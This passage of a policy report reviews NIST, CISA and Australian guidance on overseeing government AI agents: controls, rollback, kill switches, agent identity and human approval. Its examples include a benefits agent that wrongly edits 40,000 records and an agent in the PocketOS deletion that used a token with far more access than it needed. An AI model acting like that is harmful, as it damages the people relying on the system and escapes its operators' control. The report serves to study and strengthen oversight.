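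Practice already seems to have moved beyond this. According to the opening of the same document, agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defense. The Justice Department lists PATTERN, its tool for estimating prisoners' risk of reoffending, as both agentic and high-impact. The department may be using "agentic" loosely, since a tool can score people without taking any action. If the label is accurate, though, this use is far from low-risk. Staff cuts also push agencies to give agents more work, and the Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable" proposed doing so.

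None of this advice is mandatory. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but this document isn't one, and its disclaimer tells readers not to rely on it "in any particular circumstance." An authorizing official could still use the advice as a reason to refuse an agent access to a payment system.

### NIST's planned overlays

The agent overlays proposed in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* could turn this kind of advice into specific security controls. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026.

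NIST has shown the most detail for a different kind of AI. In January 2026, NIST (2026) outlined an overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts things such as which machine will break down or which job applicant will do well. The outline treats the configuration management (CM), contingency planning (CP) and other relevant controls as follows:

| Control | Place in the outline |
|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Selected, with added discussion |
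| CM-4, impact analysis | Selected, with added discussion |
| CM-3, CM-4(1), CM-5 and CM-6 | Proposed for inclusion |
| SI-15, output checks | Proposed for inclusion |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Proposed for inclusion |
| CM-2(3), earlier configurations | Not listed |
| All CP controls | Not listed |

The missing CP controls matter less than they might seem, because NIST assumes that an agency already follows the moderate baseline, which includes backups, recovery and keeping earlier configurations. NIST also describes its list as incomplete. But it added AI-specific discussion to CM-2 and CM-4, which are in the moderate baseline too, and it could do the same for CP-9, for example by explaining how to back up an agent's memory.

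SI-15 and SI-17 are promising additions because no baseline includes them. SI-15 could cover the payment-list check that would have exposed the benefits agent's errors in time.

For CM-2, NIST suggests including a model's software, data pipelines and configuration files in the baseline configuration. Similar guidance for agents could settle whether the baseline should also include their instructions and memory. For CM-4, NIST warns that small configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behavior, so agencies should analyze how changes affect behavior as well as security.

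NIST put both points in the discussion, which adds no requirements. Its guidance on the 11 controls it worked through doesn't change what an agency must do. For the control on vulnerability scanning, NIST suggests how to fill in a blank in the control's text.

The way NIST builds the overlays could also leave out errors that no attacker caused. NIST starts from a catalog of attacks on AI and looks for controls that counter them. An agent overlay built this way might miss the benefits agent's errors, because nobody attacked that agent. NIST could avoid this by also starting from ways that agents fail without being attacked.

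### When the overlays might arrive

NIST's schedule has already slipped. NIST originally planned to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the quarter ending June 30, 2026. The project page, as updated on October 20, still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline.

The agent volume, IR 8605D, is the last in a planned series of five reports. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources." An agency that wants to have an AI agent running early that year will probably have to choose its own controls.

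The finished overlays may be optional too. NIST plans to publish them as interagency reports. Under Circular A-130, agencies are to apply such reports where appropriate and when OMB directs them to. Under the outline, agencies would apply the overlay's controls "on an as-needed basis." OMB could make the agent overlay mandatory by instructing agencies to use it.

### What NIST has asked about undoing an agent's actions

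NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) did at least ask how widely organizations use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions." This was part of one of nine questions that NIST told respondents to prioritize if they were short of time. Another of the nine covered human approval for consequential actions.

NIST limited the request to agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, which fits the benefits agent well. It also counted a model that pursues the wrong goal as a security risk, even if nobody has hacked it, so the request covers more than attacks.

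More than 80 organizations and individuals sent substantive comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed them for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026). They found that monitoring with rollback was among the most frequent specific requests. For example, the software company Elastic proposed a security center that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and rolls back their actions before damage spreads.

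Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the incident definitions in FISMA and in NIST's incident response guide don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. The benefits agency would face that problem on Thursday afternoon, when it had to decide whether 40,000 wrong edits counted as an incident.

NIST may address this. NIST's *AI Incident Response* slides propose one effort on attacks against AI and another on AI misuse and malfunction. The second could cover an agent that misreads incomes, but NIST wants it to focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety," so wrongly stopped benefits might not get much attention.

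### Identifying agents and switching them off

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The identity research could help most with reversal, because technicians can't undo an agent's changes until they know which ones it made.

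NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and whether parts of its identity should last for only one task. If each task had its own identity, technicians could reverse Tuesday's edits without touching the agent's correct work from Monday. Revoking the agent's keys would stop it without locking out a caseworker.

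The paper is still a draft that outlines a proposed project, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. But some of the technology already exists. NIST said in an August 2026 blog post that organizations can give agents narrowly limited access tokens. Such tokens might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent found a token with far more access than it needed.

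Two broader NIST documents are also relevant to stopping and recovery. MANAGE 2.4, an item in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from 2023, calls for people and mechanisms ready to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results don't match its intended use. This clearly covers an agent with valid permissions, because it depends on what the system does and not on whether someone broke in, but disengaging an agent doesn't repair its earlier work.

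The draft Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Recovery is one of the framework's six functions, so agencies can use the profile to plan how to recover from an agent's mistakes. Like MANAGE 2.4, it doesn't create a new duty to reverse those mistakes.

### Australia's guidance for government agents

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written guidance on agentic AI specifically for government. It recommends "kill switches, rollback, and secure decommissioning" to halt an agent quickly, contain the harm and restore "the last known safe state." A kill switch stops the agent at once.

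This recommendation is more direct than anything in M-25-21, which requires human intervention and fail-safes but doesn't mention rollback. However, it appears under decommissioning, the stage when an agency retires a system, so an agency might plan for a safe shutdown but not for repairing errors the system makes while in use. Separate guidance on monitoring does call for timely "fallback actions and remediation."

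The phrase "last known safe state" has the same weakness as "known state" in CP-10, because returning the whole benefits database to that state would erase the staff's correct changes.

The Digital Transformation Agency recommends oversight arrangements such as a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the agent works by itself while a person watches and steps in when necessary. This avoids the delay of approving every action, but the person has to notice any problem in time.

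The agency describes its addendum as best-practice guidance that extends an existing technical standard for AI. Australian agencies must still follow the relevant laws and policies, but the recommendation on kill switches and rollback doesn't appear to bind them by itself.

### Would more approvals help?

A person who has to approve too many actions may stop reading them. *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance, says, "If every tool call needs a tap, you do not have a control." It recommends saving human approval for rare, high-impact steps.

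The joint advice from the six security agencies mostly avoids this problem by focusing on costly or irreversible actions. Several companies told NIST that oversight should increase as agents become more independent and the stakes rise. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

One approval would work well for that contract, but a person couldn't realistically approve each of the benefits agent's 40,000 small changes. An agency could instead ask for approval only when the total passes a limit, and have the reviewer check a sample.

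The timing of these checks matters more when agents run for longer. Egan and Withers note in *Agent Security RFI* that agents used to finish tasks quickly while people stayed meaningfully involved, but that agents now increasingly work on their own for long periods. If a reviewer checks only at the end of a three-hour run, the agent may already have made all its changes.

### Cost and delay

Safeguards also cost money. The App Association, a trade group, warned NIST that guidance designed around the resources of giant cloud companies could shut out small developers. That could leave agencies with fewer suppliers.

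Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but don't think it is a major problem yet, because many kinds of companies compete to build parts of agent systems. They worry more about NIST choosing one company's approach to agent identity, which every competitor would then have to build around. NIST could reduce that risk by specifying the result it wants, such as a reliable list of an agent's changes, and leaving the design open.

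They also expect voluntary standards to become hard to avoid, because courts, insurers and government buyers may adopt them. That worries companies, but it could help the benefits agency. If federal contracts require NIST's agent standards, agencies could get better logs and rollback tools even if OMB never makes the overlays mandatory.

Delay also has drawbacks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents could make government much faster and improve coordination between agencies. It also warns that careless use could damage public trust.

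Good safeguards might speed up the adoption of agents, because an official who can reverse an agent's mistakes has less reason to keep it out of useful work. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that security concerns are holding back adoption, though some of those commenters sell security products and so have an interest in saying this.

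### Could agencies just tailor the existing controls?

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters most often wanted to extend existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, rather than create a separate set of rules for agents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet, a technology trade group, likewise asked for "alignment with existing risk management frameworks."

They have a good case, since the benefits agency could already adopt safe mode, two-person approval and fuller logs without any new guidance.

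But Riggs and colleagues found widespread agreement that basic security practices, while still relevant, need adapting for agents. BSA, a software industry group, told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes fixed policies difficult to enforce, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For example, an agent that can both read wage records and edit benefit records could misread one column and cut off thousands of people's benefits, which it couldn't do with either permission alone.

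Tailoring also depends on each agency finding the same problems on its own. An overlay would let NIST identify them once and give assessors something to check. It would still extend SP 800-53, so it fits what most commenters asked for.

An overlay could also go beyond the existing controls. In its January outline, NIST allows changes to a control's wording and invites suggestions for new controls. An overlay for agents could add a requirement to "list and reverse the changes made by a chosen agent during a chosen period, while preserving later changes by other users." With a deadline and a yearly test, this requirement would cover the repair the benefits agency needs on Thursday.
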